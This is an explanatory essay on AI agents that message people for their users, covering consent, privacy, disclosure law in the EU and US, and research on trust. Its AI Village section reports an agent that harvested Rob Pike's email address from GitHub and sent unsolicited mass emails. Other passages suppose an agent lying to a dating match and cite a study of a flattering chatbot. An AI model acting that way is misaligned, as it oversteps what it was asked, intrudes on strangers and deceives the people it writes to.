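Leshchikova and colleagues also estimated how often an agent's user would find a willing recipient. In their model, users have on average a 0.38 probability of definitely wanting to use an agent and a 0.116 probability of definitely engaging with one. If the platform paired people at random, about 4.4 percent of sender-recipient pairs would suit both sides (0.38 × 0.116 = 0.044). Counting each "might" as half a yes raises the two probabilities to 0.50 and 0.256, and the share of suitable pairs to 12.8 percent.

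The 0.116 is more relevant to recipients than the 4.4 percent, which is low partly because many people don't want to send an agent. It means that about 12 of every 100 people contacted by an agent would definitely engage. The number is about 8 when men's agents write to women and 13 when women's agents write to men.

These numbers don't show that the other 88 would feel wronged. Most first messages on dating sites go unanswered, and the survey didn't compare agents' messages with ones people write themselves. Someone who wouldn't talk to an agent may also not mind receiving a message from one and deleting it.

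Roughly one quarter of the survey's respondents want to send an agent but wouldn't accept one from someone else. Of them, 98 percent wanted to try an agent of their own or might try one, but only 10 percent would fully engage with an agent that contacted them. Leshchikova and colleagues suggest that people control only their own agent, and that sending one saves them effort while receiving one makes the exchange less authentic. That may explain the preference, but it doesn't justify acting on it, because someone who would refuse to talk to anyone's agent has good reason to suspect that their matches would do the same.

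One remedy is to let people send an agent only if they would accept one themselves. The researchers calculate that this rule would exclude 65 percent of likely senders and cut the share of suitable pairs from 4.4 to 2.0 percent. Each recipient would be no more likely to engage, because they would be the same people as before. The rule is fair between senders, but a woman who wants no messages from agents would still get them from people who are willing to receive such messages themselves.

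Asking recipients first works better. If agents wrote only to the most receptive quarter, the share who would definitely engage would rise from 11.6 to 39.4 percent. The platform could estimate who these people are, or let people choose on their profile whether agents may contact them. An explicit choice seems safer, because a company could use the same estimate to find people to bombard. The most receptive users tended to be frustrated by matches that came to nothing.

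This evidence comes from what people said about mock-ups rather than what they did. Respondents chose to take part, 2,385 of the 2,617 answered in Russian, and all of them used one platform. Besides the role, the two main questions differed in that only one mentioned being away. The platform ran the survey for its own product research, and two of the four authors work for a company, Fleamily. A commercial bias would more likely have exaggerated the demand for agents than shown how few people want to hear from them, although the result does help to sell a tool for finding those few. Respondents knew they were judging an agent, so their answers can't show that anyone would accept a hidden one.

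### What would the recipient be agreeing to?

Suppose Ruth ticks a box on her dating profile allowing agents to contact her, and Tom's agent writes to her. She has agreed to receive its messages, but not obviously to let it keep what she tells it about her father's death. She also hasn't agreed to become attached to Tom because of messages he didn't write.

People could reasonably accept some of these things and refuse others, which a single "accept" button doesn't allow. Daniel may be happy for Ruth's agent to arrange a lunch but not want it to store an account of his mother's illness. Another colleague may not care what software reads his emails, as long as Ruth writes the replies.

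### Thanks that nobody wanted

In December 2025 an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. The agent was part of AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch them. The goal that day was to do "random acts of kindness". Logs published by the programmer Simon Willison show that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on the site GitHub, which reveals the email address of the change's author.

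Pike's response included the words "Just fuck you all", according to Gizmodo. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted by the technology site It's FOSS, the agents interpreted the goal as sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. The agents then began to build an opt-in platform. Three known complaints out of hundreds of emails can't show how most recipients felt, since people who liked the message or deleted it had little reason to say so in public.

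The agent signed the email as an AI model, so the case is useful for judging contact separately from impersonation. It shows that an honest signature doesn't make a message welcome. The thanks were also odd, because the organisers had asked for kindness in general and no particular person's gratitude to Pike had prompted the email. If an admirer had asked an agent to help write to him, at least one person would have meant the thanks.

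AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. Even if the research is valuable, it may still be wrong to involve strangers without asking them. The organisers could have learned much the same by having the agents email volunteers.

Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* points out that Pike himself designed a program in the 1980s that posted machine-made text to an online forum for single people, where many readers took it for a person. That makes his anger a little ironic, but it doesn't make the email more welcome. Unlike the forum's readers, who were misled but could scroll past the posts, Pike knew a machine had written to him, and its email came to his own inbox.

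### What happens to the reply?

In a group chat that Borges's agent Liv had joined, a friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv didn't react to it. The friend had agreed to Liv's presence, but nobody had explained that the agent could store every message and picture in a memory that belonged to Borges. Borges and Gill argue that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process what people write. They think people overlook the difference because they are used to chatbots whose memory serves the person chatting. OpenAI's ChatGPT, by contrast, doesn't use personal memories in group chats or create new ones from them.

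Borges and Gill faced the same problem in their research. Twelve friends had agreed to answer questions about Liv, but that agreement didn't clearly cover analysis of their chat messages. The researchers had to go back and ask for permission, and all 13 people whose messages they used agreed.

The agent also changed after people had agreed to it. Liv entered its first group on 9 February 2026, and over that month and the next, Borges gave it more memory and more access to his calendar and email. People who agreed in the first week were soon talking to an agent that could remember and look up much more. Objections may be more common than this account suggests, because it leaves out the people who declined to join a group with Liv or who left, and because Borges sells such agents.

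As discussed earlier, Liv's friends couldn't tell who had prompted a message. That matters for consent too, because a friend who answers Liv doesn't know whether Borges will read the answer. She may tell the agent something she meant for him to read, or something she would never have told him.

When Daniel writes to Ruth about his mother's final weeks, he accepts that Ruth will read the email and remember some of it. She may mention it to her husband. If she uses an agent, it reads the email too, and may keep it word for word. Months later, when Ruth asks for help consoling another colleague, the agent might suggest adding that Daniel had found the hospice a great comfort. This could happen without any hacking, while the agent was trying to help. Ruth could have shared the same detail herself, but she had heard Daniel lower his voice when he talked about it at work, and would probably have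 known not to.

Recipients also react differently to private information when an agent passes it on. Guo and colleagues asked 169 Americans to judge messages in situations such as one friend telling another about Emily, who has left an abusive relationship. Each situation had nine versions of the message. The vaguest one about Emily said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing named her and described where she jogged every morning. Participants imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person discussed, and chose the versions they would be comfortable with. The researchers told about half of them that the sender's agent would send the message automatically.

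Recipients were less comfortable with messages that identified someone by name when an agent sent them. Acceptance fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when senders shared information about themselves, and by 13 to 15 points when they shared it about someone else. Recipients were 14 to 16 points more comfortable with detailed messages from an agent about somebody they couldn't identify. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers picked situations that break ordinary privacy norms, so routine messages may cause much less concern.

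Participants also often disagreed with each other. Two participants with the same role and the same kind of sender agreed on only 59 percent of the versions of a message, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An agent therefore can't rely on general good manners to work out what Daniel wants to keep private.

Ruth can't always ask Daniel for permission in advance, because an agent that watches her inbox reads a stranger's first email as soon as it arrives, even if the email says that the sender doesn't want an AI to read it. The better protection is to limit what the agent does next. It could use Daniel's email only to answer him, and keep nothing from it in long-term memory unless he agrees. These limits would protect Daniel even if he had never heard of the agent.

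### Intimacy on borrowed words

Suppose Tom lets an agent write his messages to Ruth, who finds them funny and perceptive. After three weeks, Tom and Ruth meet and sleep together. Tom never mentions the agent, and Ruth would have said no if she had known. It is debatable whether she consented.

Philosophers disagree about when deception invalidates consent to sex. On a strict view, people are entitled to choose whom they sleep with for any reason that matters to them, even one that others find silly. So if Tom hides a fact that would have made Ruth refuse, she hasn't agreed to what happens, whether the fact is about his marriage, his job or who wrote his messages.

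The main objection is that this view condemns too much. People understate their age, exaggerate their success and pretend to love each other's favourite films. If such lies cancelled consent whenever the truth would have changed someone's mind, many ordinary seductions would be sexual assaults. On a more lenient view, Ruth agreed to sleep with a particular man, and she did. Tom wronged her by deceiving her, but that is a different and usually lesser wrong than sexual assault. People who hold this view normally make exceptions for lies about what the act is or who the other person is. A man who gets into a woman's bed in the dark by pretending to be her husband, for example, doesn't have her consent.

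Defenders of the strict view can reply that some violations of consent are much worse than others, and that the law needn't punish them all. They can also question why identity should be special, since the woman in the dark wants her husband because of what he is to her, just as Ruth wanted Tom because of what he seemed to be.

Hidden authorship is hard to classify in this dispute because it resembles both kinds of lie. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane listens from her balcony at night as Cyrano pretends to be Christian. His words persuade her to grant a kiss, and Christian climbs up to receive it. She knows that she is kissing Christian, but she granted the kiss to the man who had been speaking, and that was Cyrano.

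Unlike Roxane, Ruth has spent a whole evening with Tom in person. If the messages only got her to the restaurant and she consented because she enjoyed his company, his silence probably does not cancel her consent, though she may still be angry about it. The case against Tom is stronger if the evening was dull and Ruth stayed because she kept thinking of what she believed he had written about losing a parent. Tom would then have let her rely on the agent's words for a decision about her own body.

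An agent can also deceive someone without its user knowing. If Tom's agent tells Ruth that he is divorced when he is only separated, and he never reads the conversation, he hasn't lied to her. But that hardly matters for Ruth's choice, because she is just as misinformed. Tom can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know, since he decided not to read what the agent was telling her in his name.

The two views differ less when the intimacy takes place entirely in messages. Suppose Ruth sends Tom a sexual message at midnight, and his agent replies while he is asleep. She agreed to an exchange with Tom, but he isn't taking part. Even the lenient view has an exception for this, because she is deceived about who is replying.

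### Paying to talk to a stand-in

Human stand-ins already hold such conversations for money. On OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content, fans can exchange private messages with the creators whose videos they buy. Subscribers have sued Fenix, the company behind the site, and several agencies that manage its creators. They allege that the agencies hire "chatters" to pose as the creators, using scripts designed to get as much money as possible from each fan. 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking* describes a separate suit by two men from Illinois. According to VICE, the stand-in is sometimes an AI chatbot, although those two men had only suspicions, not hard evidence.

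In May 2026 a federal court in California dismissed most of the first group's claims. Tushnet (2026), in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*, explains that OnlyFans offered subscribers the chance to "Direct message with this user", but that this wording wasn't in its terms of service and so wasn't a contractual promise. The fraud claim against OnlyFans failed partly because the site had disclosed that third parties might be involved. internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* adds that the subscribers hadn't specified which false statements each of them saw and relied on.

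So the court didn't rule that the fans had agreed to talk to stand-ins, or that impersonating a creator is harmless. It also left open some claims about a site's own promises. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from many claims over what their users post, but the court held that it didn't cover OnlyFans' own statements about "authentic" connections.

One claim against the agencies survived, under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which restricts when companies that supply videos can reveal who watched what. The fans alleged that they had sent their full names and photos of their faces in chats, and that the agencies let the chatters see these along with the videos each fan had requested. At this stage, the fans had more success complaining that chatters had read their messages than that chatters had written the ones they received. This is partly an accident of American law, which has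 a statute about video records but no similar one about impersonating someone in an intimate chat.

Privacy claims can also fail. In an earlier ruling in December 2025, the court rejected a wiretapping claim because the chatters read the messages after they arrived rather than in transit. Goldman, in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, expects many more lawsuits from people who thought they were talking to a human but were talking to AI.

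The site listed direct messages among the benefits of subscribing, which weakens the argument that fans should know a creator with hundreds of thousands of subscribers can't chat with them all. A creator may have excellent reasons not to read messages from strangers, but she could still say on her page that a team or an agent answers them. Fans who only want the fantasy could keep paying for it.

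### Nobody needs permission to send a letter

Ruth doesn't need Daniel's permission to send him a condolence note drafted by an agent if she has read it and means it. People have always written to others without asking first, and the software's help is no reason to require permission in this case. Daniel still gets one note from one person who is sorry, and an email asking whether he would accept AI-assisted condolences would be much worse than the note.

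Uninvited letters are easy to tolerate because each one takes somebody time to write. Suppose Daniel works with 200 people, and all of them have given their agents the same standing instruction as Ruth. The agents read about his mother's death in the staff bulletin at nine, and by ten Daniel has 200 condolence notes. If he spends a minute on each, he will be reading for more than three hours. None of his colleagues has acted unreasonably, and many of them don't yet know that she has died.

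Some laws already limit unwanted bulk messages. In the United States, people can join a national Do Not Call Registry to stop marketing calls, though courts disagree about whether the underlying law covers texts. Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) reports that a federal court in Arizona decided in April 2026 that it did, in the case of a man who said he had received 350 marketing texts despite registering in 2004. In FindLaw's *James v. Smarter Contact, Inc*, a federal judge in Florida disagreed, reasoning that a "telephone call" didn't include a text message when Congress passed the law in 1991. Neither decision would help Daniel, since condolences aren't marketing. But an agent could check a similar list before it sends a personal message that its user hasn't read.

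Concealment further weakens the comparison with letters. Someone who gets a letter can see who it claims to be from and throw it away. Leshchikova and colleagues point out that people who would decline contact with an agent can't do so if they can't detect it. Daniel may be willing to spend an evening writing to Ruth about his mother, but not five minutes writing to her software. If he can't tell which of them he is writing to, he loses a choice that an ordinary letter would leave him.

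Unlike a letter, an agent can also look up the recipient beforehand and read the answer. Pike's address was technically public, but he hadn't given it to the agent, and a human admirer might have taken its absence from his public profile as a hint not to write. Once Daniel replies, the agent can store what he wrote and use it elsewhere, though the right to send someone a letter has never included the right to use the answer however one likes.

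The recipient's agreement matters more as the agent does more. Ruth doesn't need Daniel's permission to send a note she has read and adopted as her own. If her agent sends personal notes on a standing instruction, Daniel should at least be able to stop them. She should ask him herself before the agent holds a personal conversation with him in her name or keeps what he confides. She could write, "My agent looks after my diary. Is it all right if it emails you about lunch?" If he says yes, he has agreed to emails about lunch but not to messages about his mother.

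Daniel also has to be free to refuse. If Ruth is his manager, he may agree because refusing would make him look difficult, so she should offer to write to him herself without waiting for him to ask. Some recipients can't agree at all. A woman with dementia who hears an app imitate her son can't assess what it is, and on a bad day she may not remember being told. Her family have to judge what she would have wanted, and one of them should listen to some of the calls to check whether they calm her.

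## Must the recipient be told, and what happens when they are?

Suppose Ruth and Daniel work in Dublin, and her agent exchanges emails with him that she never reads. Since August 2026, European law has required the company behind the agent to make sure Daniel knows he is dealing with an AI. Ruth herself has no such legal duty, and American disclosure laws mostly cover sales and elections. She may still have a moral duty to tell Daniel. But people tend to think less of a message and its sender when they learn that AI was involved, so she has a reason not to.

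### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them professionally. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but did not postpone this duty.

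Ruth isn't a provider, and she isn't a deployer either if she uses her agent for purely personal purposes. Using it for work would barely change her position. Deployers have to label deep fakes and some texts that they publish to inform the public, but private correspondence doesn't count as published, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). So a pastor who buys an agent to answer his parishioners' emails has no duty under Article 50 to tell them he uses one.

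The company that sells him the agent does have one. In its guidelines, the Commission includes managing correspondence among an agent's tasks, and it expects the agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. When a company can't predict whom its agent will write to, as is often the case, it should build and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person. On this reading, an agent may write to Daniel for Ruth but may not pose as her. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

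The duty applies only when the agent deals with Daniel directly. If Ruth copies a draft into an email, he is hearing from her. The Commission also excludes AI-written replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but it isn't enough that the person could have reviewed them. So at the approval level, the duty depends on whether Ruth actually reviews each message before she approves it, and the company can't tell from her click whether she read it.

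The duty to tell the recipient applies to a note that an AI sends on the user's standing instruction, since a single exchange is enough and the AI can start it. It may not apply to a simpler program that sends birthday wishes and can't process a reply, because the Commission counts something as an interaction only if information can pass both ways.

The Act has no exception for deception that is meant kindly. A company that sold Europeans an app like A.I.ways Call, which imitates relatives' voices for people with dementia, would have to tell patients that they were talking to an AI, in a form suited to their disability, and probably remind them. But the imitation calms a patient only if she believes she is talking to her relative. A family that thinks the app is good for her therefore probably couldn't legally buy a version that worked.

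Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text and to offer a tool that detects it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Spelling correction, translation and minor polishing don't need a mark, and neither does assistive technology that only transforms a disabled person's own words. A rewrite that changes the style or meaning does need one. Daniel won't find the mark unless he suspects the note, finds the right tool and runs the check. He would then learn that an AI wrote the text, but not whether Ruth had read it.

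A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If Daniel found out, he could complain to the authorities himself.

### American rules on bots

California has restricted the use of bots since July 2019 under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, reproduced by Public.Law. The law forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law.

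An account counts as a bot only if almost none of its activity comes from a person, according to Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots*. That would probably exclude Ruth's email account, where she still writes some of the messages. The law doesn't mention AI, as the Los Angeles Times observed in Government Technology, but this limit matters less than the others because the definition covers any kind of automation. Even if bots had sent the 20,000 emails about gas heaters, the law probably wouldn't have applied, because a vote by an air-quality board isn't an election.

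A bill to widen the law would have come much closer to protecting Daniel. It would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked what they were, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that a committee held the bill back that August. California has since passed a law on customer service chatbots and already had a disclosure rule for companion chatbots, as CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) explains. Both concern people who contact a company or open an app, but Daniel only opened his email.

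The rules for campaigns are also narrower than Javaid reported in July 2026. Javaid wrote that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, but California's bot law doesn't mention a first message and applies only when there is an intent to deceive. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) covers political communication and advertising. According to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, it requires the label "This content generated by artificial intelligence" when someone uses AI to impersonate a person's voice or likeness. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill mandating disclosure of use of artificial intelligence in political communications* describes the impersonation as visual or audible. A cloned voice clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue about whether a text message does if it only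 reads as though the candidate had typed it.

New Jersey's proposal fits AI texting better. It would cover chatbots that use generative AI to give voters information about an election or about a candidate's record, positions or qualifications, according to *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The agent that promised Ruth that the maternity ward would stay open would fall under it, because Helen Park is running for the state legislature and the agent describes her positions. LegiList's *A 4729* shows that the bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee in May 2026.

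None of these American rules requires anyone to tell Daniel who wrote a condolence note, or to tell Ruth who wrote Tom's messages on a dating app. A pastor's agent can answer a parishioner without identifying itself. Fraud law may help people who lose money, but most people who discover that an agent wrote the messages in a friendship or romance have lost something other than money. The gap is smaller in the EU, where an agent that writes by itself should identify itself. But even there, nobody has to tell the recipient that an agent wrote a message the user pasted in without reading.

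### How a label changes people's opinion

Researchers have found that disclosing AI use lowers trust well beyond love letters and apologies. Schilke and Reimann found this effect across 13 pre-registered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, even among those who already suspected AI use, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews. They attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, or how far people see the behaviour as proper and accepted.

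This differs from the explanation for love letters, in which people took the saved effort as a sign that the sender cared less. If legitimacy matters most, the penalty should shrink as AI help becomes normal. Some people once thought it rude to type a personal letter, and hardly anyone does now. If effort matters most, the penalty may last, because an easy message will still be weak evidence of devotion even when such messages are common. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann found smaller drops in trust among people with a favourable view of AI. That fits the legitimacy explanation slightly better, although people who like AI may also care less about effort.

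Some labels change people's opinion of the work itself. In one experiment described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the label named AI as the artist. In another, readers preferred news articles they were told a person had written, even though the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility when nobody knew the source.

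Other labels affect only the author's reputation. *LLM or Human?* cites a finding by Rae that readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its writer had used AI, but considered writers who used AI less qualified and less hard-working. That judgment matters a great deal for a condolence note, though it would hardly matter for a company's instruction manual.

A label has much less effect when people already know the information it contains. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with its users. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no measurable difference to what they thought of it. Labels that warned about the flattery lowered their trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on how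 much the chatbot's advice swayed them.

Daniel doesn't know that Ruth's agent is writing, so he would learn something from the same plain label. But the experiment gives us reason to doubt that disclosure protects voters from persuasion. A voter who reads "I am an AI" and keeps texting knows what she is talking to, but may still believe whatever it tells her about hospitals.

### Guessing who wrote it

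Recipients who get no disclosure can only guess. The European Commission thinks it is becoming harder for people to know whether they are dealing with an AI, so it lets companies skip the notice only when there is almost no doubt. Wrong guesses also harm people who didn't use AI. If Daniel receives 100 condolence notes, 20 of them written by agents, and judges 60 percent of each kind correctly, he will suspect 12 of the agents' notes and 32 of the 80 that people wrote. Nearly three-quarters of his suspicions will be wrong. Even if agents had written half the notes, 40 percent of his suspicions would be wrong.

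Those mistakes probably wouldn't affect everyone equally. Someone who learned English from textbooks or always writes in complete, rather formal sentences may look more like a chatbot than someone who types in lower case. Tom could also tell his agent to misspell a few words.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are reading a mixture of AI and human work. Most inboxes now contain such a mixture. Zhu and Molnar found in early 2025 that recipients rarely suspected AI in ordinary messages, but some daters Ante interviewed had already started setting traps for their matches. As more people hear about agents that send email, Daniel will probably become suspicious too, like those daters. He would lose something even if every note he received were genuine, because he would be checking his colleagues' condolences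 for signs of AI in the week of his mother's funeral.

The marks that Article 50 requires could eventually replace some of this guesswork. Finding one would be fairly good evidence that an AI produced the text, but a missing mark would be only weak evidence that a person wrote it. The sender might have used a system that doesn't add marks or rewritten the draft until the mark disappeared, and a two-line note may be too short to carry a reliable mark.

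### Why honest senders lose

The penalty gives senders a reason to hide that an agent wrote their note, which is what recipients would most like to know. Suppose Daniel rates his colleagues from 0 to 10. He gives a colleague 10 if he is sure she wrote her note herself, and 6 if she admits that an agent wrote it. If a note doesn't mention AI, he thinks there is a probability p that an agent wrote it, so he gives the sender 10 − 4p.

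When p is 0.4, a user who stays silent about the agent gets 8.4, and one who admits using it gets 6. When p is 0.8, the silent user still gets 6.8. Even if Daniel is certain that every undisclosed note came from an agent, both users get the same. So an agent's user never gains by being honest, however suspicious Daniel becomes. Colleagues who wrote their own notes also get only 8.4 or 6.8, so they lose out too when others stay silent.

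Economists have a well-known argument that this kind of silence shouldn't last. If the seller of a used car can prove that it is sound, he will, and buyers will then assume the worst about sellers who say nothing. But the argument depends on proof, and anyone can write "I wrote this myself" at the end of a condolence note, whether or not it's true. The claim would also make Daniel wonder why they felt the need to say so.

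Suppose there is a chance q that Daniel catches a colleague hiding an agent, and that he then gives them only 3. Silence now earns (1 − q)(10 − 4p) + 3q on average. Admission is the better choice if q is above 44 percent when p is 0.4, or above 21 percent when p is 0.8. Rising suspicion therefore makes honesty more attractive, but only if there is also a real risk of being caught.

That risk depends heavily on how much the user delegated. Nobody is likely to discover that an agent suggested the second sentence of Ruth's note, but if it spent an evening telling Daniel about her father's death, one question in the corridor could expose her. So the users with the most to disclose are the least able to rely on secrecy, at least when they will meet the recipient. A campaign that texts strangers runs much less risk, which is a good reason for the law to concentrate on such cases.

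### Is it worse to be found out?

The score of 3 is based on the assumption that exposure does more harm than admission. This seems likely, because someone who has been caught must explain both using the agent and hiding it. Exposure also casts doubt on earlier messages. The wife who discovered that ChatGPT had written her husband's cards and apologies had months of them to reconsider. If he had mentioned ChatGPT when he gave her the first card, she might have been disappointed only by that card.

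But the Vanderbilt letter shows that admitting to AI use can also hurt the sender. Without the line crediting ChatGPT, students would probably have taken it for an ordinary official letter. Neither case shows how much difference disclosure usually makes, because people who never learn that a card was written by AI can't report it online.

The difference must also depend on what Ruth's silence implied. Daniel has no reason to feel deceived if he learns that software corrected her commas. He has more reason if he thanked her for her beautiful words and she accepted the compliment. If he asked whether she wrote the note and she said yes, he would learn that she lied about something she could easily have admitted.

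An admission can also come too late to count. If Tom tells Ruth about his agent before they meet, she can laugh, ask to see what he is like without it, or cancel. If he tells her the morning after they have slept together, he is more honest than a man who never tells her, but she has already made the decision she needed that information for.

### What to say, and where to say it

A line under the signature, such as "Written with AI", is the easiest form of disclosure but one of the least useful, because Daniel reaches it only after the note has moved him. If the same line appears under every email from Ruth, including the one about parking, he will stop noticing it. The Commission warns of this effect, which designers call "banner blindness".

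The line is also vague. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, teachers, school administrators and a student in Pakistan considered the case of a teacher who drafts feedback on a weak essay with AI and then edits it. The participants took disclosure as a statement about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Daniel could likewise take "Written with AI" to mean that Ruth never read the note. If she had spent half an hour correcting it, the line would be true but misleading. "I had some help with the wording" would be more accurate, and it sounds natural.

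A more detailed disclosure isn't always better. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) gave 40 participants news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. They found that only some disclosures lowered trust, and that readers' wish for openness conflicted with their trust in AI-assisted news. The study was small and tested news readers rather than mourners, but a paragraph about software would be out of place in a condolence note regardless of its effect on trust.

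An agent that writes on its own should disclose that it is an AI at the start, before the recipient confides anything. The Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. It rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, and ambiguous words such as "assistant". By that standard, the agent that texted Wisconsin voters as "a virtual assistant" might not have been clear enough, because human virtual assistants also exist. Josh Justice, who opposes AI texting altogether, told Javaid that campaigns should at least tell voters immediately that they are talking to persuasive bots.

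In personal conversations, what matters most is whether the named person has read the message or will read the answer. The Commission's two facts, that the writer is an AI and whom it acts for, don't cover this. The man who wrote to his pastor about drinking, for example, wrongly believed that the pastor knew. An opening such as "This is the church's AI system. The pastor hasn't seen your message. Shall I ask him to call you tomorrow?" would correct that belief and could also lead to a call from the pastor.

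The Commission considers one notice at the start usually enough, but it recommends reminders where people may be distressed or become attached. If Daniel is arranging lunch with Ruth through her agent and then begins to write about the hospice, he may have started treating the agent as Ruth. The agent should stop him at that point and offer to pass the conversation to her.

At a minimum, both Ruth and her agent should answer truthfully when asked. The Commission expects agents to do this, and also to speak up when a person seems confused about what they are dealing with. But if disclosure happened only when someone asked, it would protect only people suspicious enough to ask, and trusting people would be misled. Asking is also awkward, since Daniel can hardly reply to a condolence note by asking whether the sender wrote it.

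If the email service or dating app automatically labels every message written with its built-in tool, the label doesn't depend on the sender's honesty, and Tom can't gain an advantage over more scrupulous men by leaving it off. But he could have a different app write his messages and paste them in. If Ruth was used to seeing labels, she would be more confident than before that he had written these unlabeled messages himself. A label that covered any use of the tool would also mark the message of a man with dyslexia who used it to fix his spelling.

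A platform could avoid some of these problems by labelling a message "sent automatically" when the user didn't press "send". It can detect whether Ruth pressed the button, but not whether she meant a sentence or even read it. The label would be true, short and hard to misunderstand, and it wouldn't apply to people who only had help with their wording.

### What each level calls for

The table compares what the Commission expects an agent to disclose with what the user should make sure the recipient knows.

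| Level of delegation | What the agent must disclose in the EU | What the user should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing to the recipient | The truth, if asked |
| Drafting | Nothing visible to the recipient | The truth, if asked, and sooner if the recipient is relying on the wording to judge what the user is like |
| Sending after approval | Nothing visible, if the user properly reviewed the message | The same as for a draft if she read it; if not, that she hasn't read it |
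| Sending on a standing instruction | That it is an AI, and whom it acts for | At the top, that an agent sent the message and she hasn't read it |
| Whole conversation | That it is an AI and whom it acts for, with reminders in sensitive cases | Before it starts, that an agent is writing and whether she will read the replies |

Some messages in the fourth row shouldn't be sent at all, and labeling them accurately makes this clear. An accurate label on Ruth's automatic condolences would read "An agent sent this for Ruth, who hasn't heard about your mother yet". No one would want to receive that, and Ruth wouldn't want to send it. An accurate label on "Ruth is on leave until Monday" would do no harm.

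In the first three rows, light help usually needs no announcement. If Ruth has adopted the agent's words, Daniel isn't mistaken about anything important when he takes the note as hers. People don't mention it when a sister suggests a better ending or they find a word in a dictionary. An announcement could even mislead Daniel if he took it to mean that Ruth hadn't bothered. And if everyone disclosed every correction, the same disclosure would apply to a fixed comma and to a conversation that nobody read, and recipients would learn to ignore it.

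The best objection is that recipients care even about light help. Claessens and colleagues found that people thought less of a sender who had openly used AI only for ideas and feedback, so a user who doesn't mention such help is withholding something that might change the recipient's opinion. Users are also poor judges of how much help they had, and a man who kept only one in ten of his own sentences may sincerely describe the AI's changes as polishing.

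But people don't owe each other every fact that might make the other think less of them. Daniel might also think less of the note if he knew that Ruth had written it during a dull meeting, and she needn't tell him that either. She may not, however, let him rely on a false belief about something that matters to his choices. She asks nothing of him in the note, so who chose the words matters little to his choices. Tom's messages are different, even if he reads and approves every one, because Ruth is using them to decide whether to meet him and later whether to trust him. The same goes for wedding vows, which a bride may take as her partner's own account of why he is marrying her. He can have help with those too, but he should tell her before the wedding.

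## What should an assistant do when asked to speak for its user?

A groom may well ask an AI assistant for help with his wedding vows before telling his bride. The assistant could write the vows, ask him what he loves about her, or refuse. His bride has no say at that point, and what she hears at the wedding depends partly on how a company trained the assistant to respond.

### What OpenAI allows

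OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has revised the text since October 2025, but the summaries of the changes in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention sending messages for users, so the October rules on that subject probably still stand.

Some rules are fixed, and others are defaults that users can change. One fixed rule is that an agent must stay within a "scope of autonomy", an understanding it shares with the user about what it may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI counts sending an email as a side effect, like spending money or deleting a file, and wants agents to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest what to say, but it may never message the colleague on its own initiative.

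Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. OpenAI doesn't specify how long a scope can last, but Ruth's standing instruction to write something kind to colleagues, which she gave months before Daniel's mother died, might already have expired. OpenAI also doesn't want agents to request approval for every trivial step, because users would get into the habit of confirming everything. If Ruth approves 40 messages a day without reading them, she has in effect given a standing instruction.

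The rule on honesty protects recipients less, because users can explicitly override it. By default, a model shouldn't mislead its user or a third party, either by saying something false or by leaving out something important. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints in a conversation shouldn't shift defaults like truthfulness, and that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible.

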